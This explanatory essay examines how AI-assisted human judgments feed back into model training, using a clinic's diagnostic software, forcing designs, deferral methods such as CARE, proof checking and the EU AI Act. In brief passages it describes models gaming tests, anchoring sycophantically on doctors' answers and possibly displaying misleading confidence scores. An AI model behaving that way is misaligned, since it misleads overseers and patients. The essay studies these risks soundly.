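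Forcing designs do not always reduce reliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A doctor can't check a diagnosis that easily when the patient has vague fatigue.

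The kind of question reviewers are asked also affects how much they over-rely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written drafts along with the AI's plan for each one. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most without making the task more demanding, though participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds may have had no benefit or even done harm, so adding more safeguards to the same screen won't necessarily make people more careful.

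### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's

A clinic can ask doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's opinion. Advice on that patient then can't have influenced the recorded judgment, although advice on earlier patients may have. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with showing the AI's opinion first, in a randomized trial where 70 doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% using ordinary medical references and web searches, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion.

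The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first, a significant difference. Having doctors judge first may therefore make patients' care worse. The clinic would also have to choose between training on the doctors' independent answers, which score 75%, and training on their AI-influenced answers, which score 82%.

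Doctors' opinions can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyze each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it anchored on them anyway. A doctor could then mistake the AI's repetition of her own opinion for independent confirmation. The software could prevent this by running the model before giving it the doctor's answers. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* similarly suggests recording both judgments before either side sees the other's, but presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

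### Hints, rotation and practice without AI

Giving hints instead of answers prevented a loss of learning in the Turkish schools, but the tutor had been given the correct solutions. No one can supply those for a new patient. In a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but a complete solution worked even better. Hints may suit medical students better than doctors who are short of time.

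Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people preserve their skills by regularly doing their usual tasks without AI, rotating between assisted and unassisted work, and taking enforced breaks. They also suggest that AI agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and group related actions for review, so that people have fewer requests to click through. An advantage of breaks and rotation is that they don't depend on a tired person noticing her own carelessness. However, Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures, and nobody knows how much unaided practice a doctor would need.

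Practicing without AI can also lead to more errors. In the earlier example, a doctor correctly diagnosed 80 of 100 patients on her own and 96 with the model. If she worked unaided one day in ten, she would misdiagnose about 1.6 more patients per 100 than if she always used the model. The clinic could avoid these errors by having her practice on old cases, but that would take up working time.

### Separating assisted decisions in the database

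If the clinic labels each diagnosis as assisted or unaided, it can give the unaided ones more weight in training. Suppose doctors made 100 of 1,000 diagnoses unaided, and the clinic counts each of those nine times. Unaided diagnoses then have half the total weight instead of a tenth. In Taori and Hashimoto's theory, if the assisted diagnoses simply repeat the model, the limit on bias falls from ten times the bias added in one round of training to twice that amount.

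The weighting makes the data noisier. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted diagnoses are only as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. A model trained on noisier data may add more bias in each round. Discarding the assisted diagnoses would leave only 100, and these would be less accurate on average if the model was helping doctors. The clinic also has to choose at random which patients doctors see unaided. Otherwise doctors may switch the model off mainly for easy cases, and the next model will learn little about difficult ones.

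The same problem arises with approvals of chat answers and agents' plans. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should train on approvals only if they are checked against independent measures of how carefully people reviewed the work. A developer could then give less weight to an approval that came two seconds after a long plan appeared. But people might learn to wait before clicking, and employers could use the same measurements to monitor their staff.

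Training the model on outcomes, such as laboratory results, removes the doctor's opinion from the label. As with checks of accuracy, the clinic would have to test some patients whom neither the doctor nor the model suspects of being ill. Tests cost money and can be unpleasant, and some conditions have no reliable test.

In some tasks, a computer can compare two answers without knowing the best one, so it can record the better of the person's answer and the model's. In the knapsack experiment, this would have replaced a participant's selection whenever the model's was more valuable. The recorded answer could never be worse than the model's, so retraining could not reduce quality if each new model learned the recorded answers perfectly.

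Scoring a model's outputs with a calculated measure instead of human judgment would interrupt the loop for tasks like packing a truck or planning a delivery route, but nobody can score two diagnoses this way without knowing what the patient has. The score also has to include everything that matters. If it counts only delivery time, the system will send trucks past a school when that is the fastest route, even if drivers used to avoid it.

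### Changing how the next model trains

Keeping older human data in the training set limits how far later models can drift, as the experiments on model collapse showed. The clinic could keep diagnoses its doctors made before it had the software, but these contain the doctors' old mistakes and nothing about new diseases.

For preference training, restarting each cycle from the original model may help, since it mostly stopped the growth of traits in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. The one exception used a large data set in each cycle and training steps of constant size, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Restarting prevents changes from building up in the model, but it does not remove the model's influence from the data. If users have come to prefer flattery, a fresh copy will learn that preference from their ratings. The developer also has to repeat any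 useful training that the restart erased.

In Hardt's theory, a penalty on large predictions can stop runaway feedback, but it works well only if the developer chooses it precisely. With a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 1.2, a penalty of 0.4 happens to give the right answer of 1, but a penalty of 0.3 gives 2 and one of 0.5 gives 0.67. A developer who doesn't know the strength of the feedback can therefore stabilize the model at the wrong value.

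In the theory of how a society learns from a shared AI system, slower updating and local models both helped under the conditions described earlier. But local models can run short of data. A model trained only on the diagnoses of a small clinic's two dermatologists would have few examples to learn from and would copy their personal habits.

### Choosing when to ask a person

An organization can also use people's judgment only where it adds most. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2026) presents a method called CARE for yes-or-no decisions. For each case, an AI model gives an answer and a confidence level. CARE corrects both based on where people disagreed with the model before, on the assumption that the model makes similar mistakes in similar cases. If the corrected confidence is above a threshold, the corrected answer is used. Otherwise a person decides, and their answer is final and helps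 to correct later cases. CARE also sends some confident cases to a person when the answers would be especially informative.

The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and CARE sets the threshold to keep errors below that rate. To do this, it compares the model's answers with earlier human ones and counts confident mistakes as the most serious. Those earlier cases are not a random sample, so CARE gives more weight to the ones most relevant to the current case. It repeats the calculation as the model changes, so the error limit holds on average at every step. On four data sets from language, vision, driving and robotics, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with.

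CARE learns only from human answers, so the decisions it makes alone don't become training labels. But the guarantee holds only if those human answers are always correct. If doctors are wrong in 10% of cases, a system that disagrees with them in 5% could be wrong in as many as 15%. And if doctors have learned to make the same mistakes as the model, they will agree with it more often. CARE would treat that agreement as evidence that the model had become more reliable, and would ask them less often. The guarantee also requires the mix of cases to stay the same, which it would not during an outbreak of a new disease.

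One part of this problem is that a person's answer depends on what the system shows her, which Gao and colleagues call impressionability. Their method for handling it decides whether to ask a person, what to show her, and how to combine her answer with the model's. It learns from past cases how each option affects the final answer, then usually picks the one with the lowest expected total of errors and costs.

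Suppose that, for a certain kind of case, the model alone is wrong 10% of the time. The combined decision is wrong 8% of the time if doctors see the model's answer and 5% if they don't. If the clinic counts a doctor's time as equal to 4 percentage points of error, the totals are 10 for the model alone, 12 for a doctor who sees its answer and 9 for a doctor who doesn't, so the system should ask the doctor and hide the model's answer. On a busy day, when a doctor's time counts as 6 points, the totals are 10, 14 and 11, so the model should decide alone. The method can adapt to such changes without retraining.

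Gao and colleagues tested it on simulated responses based on real interactions, on data from radiologists who worked with AI, and on house-price predictions. It did about as well as the alternatives or better. But to learn, it needs past cases with known right answers, which the clinic lacks. It would also need new data whenever doctors' reactions changed, for example because they had lost skill. An ethical objection is that a system that chooses what to show people based on how it affects their answers might learn to display a misleading confidence score, and doctors who found out might stop trusting it.

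### When a machine can check the answer

A model can improve without human labels if a computer can check its work. In mathematics, a model can write many proof attempts in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step follows from the previous ones. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A tired or flattered person can't corrupt this training signal, because the checker's result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

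In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and Lean verified some of the proofs. These results show how far AI can go beyond existing human answers in a field where machines can check its work, although we can't tell from them how much of the progress came from training on checked proofs. People still have to translate each conjecture correctly into Lean's formal language, because Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

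Software is hard to check completely. Tests can run thousands of times, but they cover only the situations somebody thought of. A model trained on test results may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

Most professional judgment has no equivalent of a proof checker. A doctor can't reliably tell from a patient's recovery or death whether the treatment was right. A lawyer waits years to learn whether a strategy worked, and never learns how another would have done. A manager who chooses between two candidates sees the work of only one. Some questions also have no single right answer, such as how much pain is worth an extra month of life.

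Some parts of these jobs are easy to check. A computer can confirm that a drug dose is within safe limits or that a cited court case exists. But if developers train mainly on these parts, models may improve at them while still depending on human approval for everything else.

### Paying for independence

If decisions made without AI improve everyone's training data, organizations can pay people to make them. A clinic, for example, could pay a doctor for the extra work, since most of the benefit goes to future users. But the clinic would have to be able to tell whether she worked without AI, which was a problem in Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

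The clinic could instead reward doctors who overrule the model when a laboratory result later proves them right. This encourages doctors to provide information the model lacks, but it also tempts them to disagree too often unless they are penalized when they are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest dropping productivity targets that discourage careful checking and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the AI's output is approved.

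A tax on AI use could make people account for the damage to shared data. The tax would have to vary by task, because the damage is small where laboratory results or other outcomes correct the data. No one has measured the damage well enough to set such a tax. In Cai's model of the economy, even a perfectly informed planner gained little once the costs of the transition were included, so a badly chosen tax could easily do more harm than good.

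### A moratorium and a limit on accuracy

MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarizes a more radical proposal, based on Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's theory of knowledge collapse. In their model, the best policy starts with a temporary moratorium on AI agents, which would give people a reason to learn for themselves again. Once general knowledge had risen above the tipping point, a permanent cap would replace the moratorium and limit the accuracy of AI advice to the level that is best in the long run.

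The benefits of capping AI accuracy are uncertain, because the paper does not estimate how likely a collapse is, but the drawbacks would be immediate. If an AI system could recognize a dangerous illness, a cap might require it to give a patient worse advice than it could. Regulators would also have to define accuracy separately for thousands of tasks and stop people from using uncapped systems from other countries.

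A cap could also harm the data in the judgment loop. A less accurate model gives people more wrong answers to accept, and many participants in the meal experiment accepted wrong answers. The cap would help only if people practiced and checked enough to make up for this.

MIT also describes a less drastic option of helping people pool what they learn through public forums, professional networks and open collections of knowledge. Mandatory training also helps, so a first step in medicine could be requiring doctors to do part of their training without AI.

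### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already has one rule on human oversight and another on retraining. Both apply to systems the law classes as "high-risk", which include many used in areas such as employment, education and credit. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to ignore or reverse the system's output.

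Making people aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because a doctor can know all about it and still accept a wrong suggestion. The experiments on cognitive forcing went further by also changing what people had to do. The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer and the organization that uses the system, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. For example, the developer designs the screen a doctor uses, but the clinic decides how many patients the doctor sees in an hour.

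The second rule, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. The wording fits a system that updates itself continuously, but it is less clear whether it covers a clinic that uses a fixed model for a year and then replaces it with one trained on that year's diagnoses, although the effect on the data could be the same.

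Compliance would also be difficult to test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which new data differ from a model's training data. Developers often check for such shifts by looking for a drop in accuracy, but people's growing agreement with the model can hide the drop, so a developer could report good results while the loop got worse.

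Neither rule applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the requirements for stand-alone systems, such as software that assesses job applicants or borrowers, were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027 for these systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Those products include medical devices, so if the clinic's diagnostic software counts as a high-risk medical device, its developer has until the 2028 date to comply.
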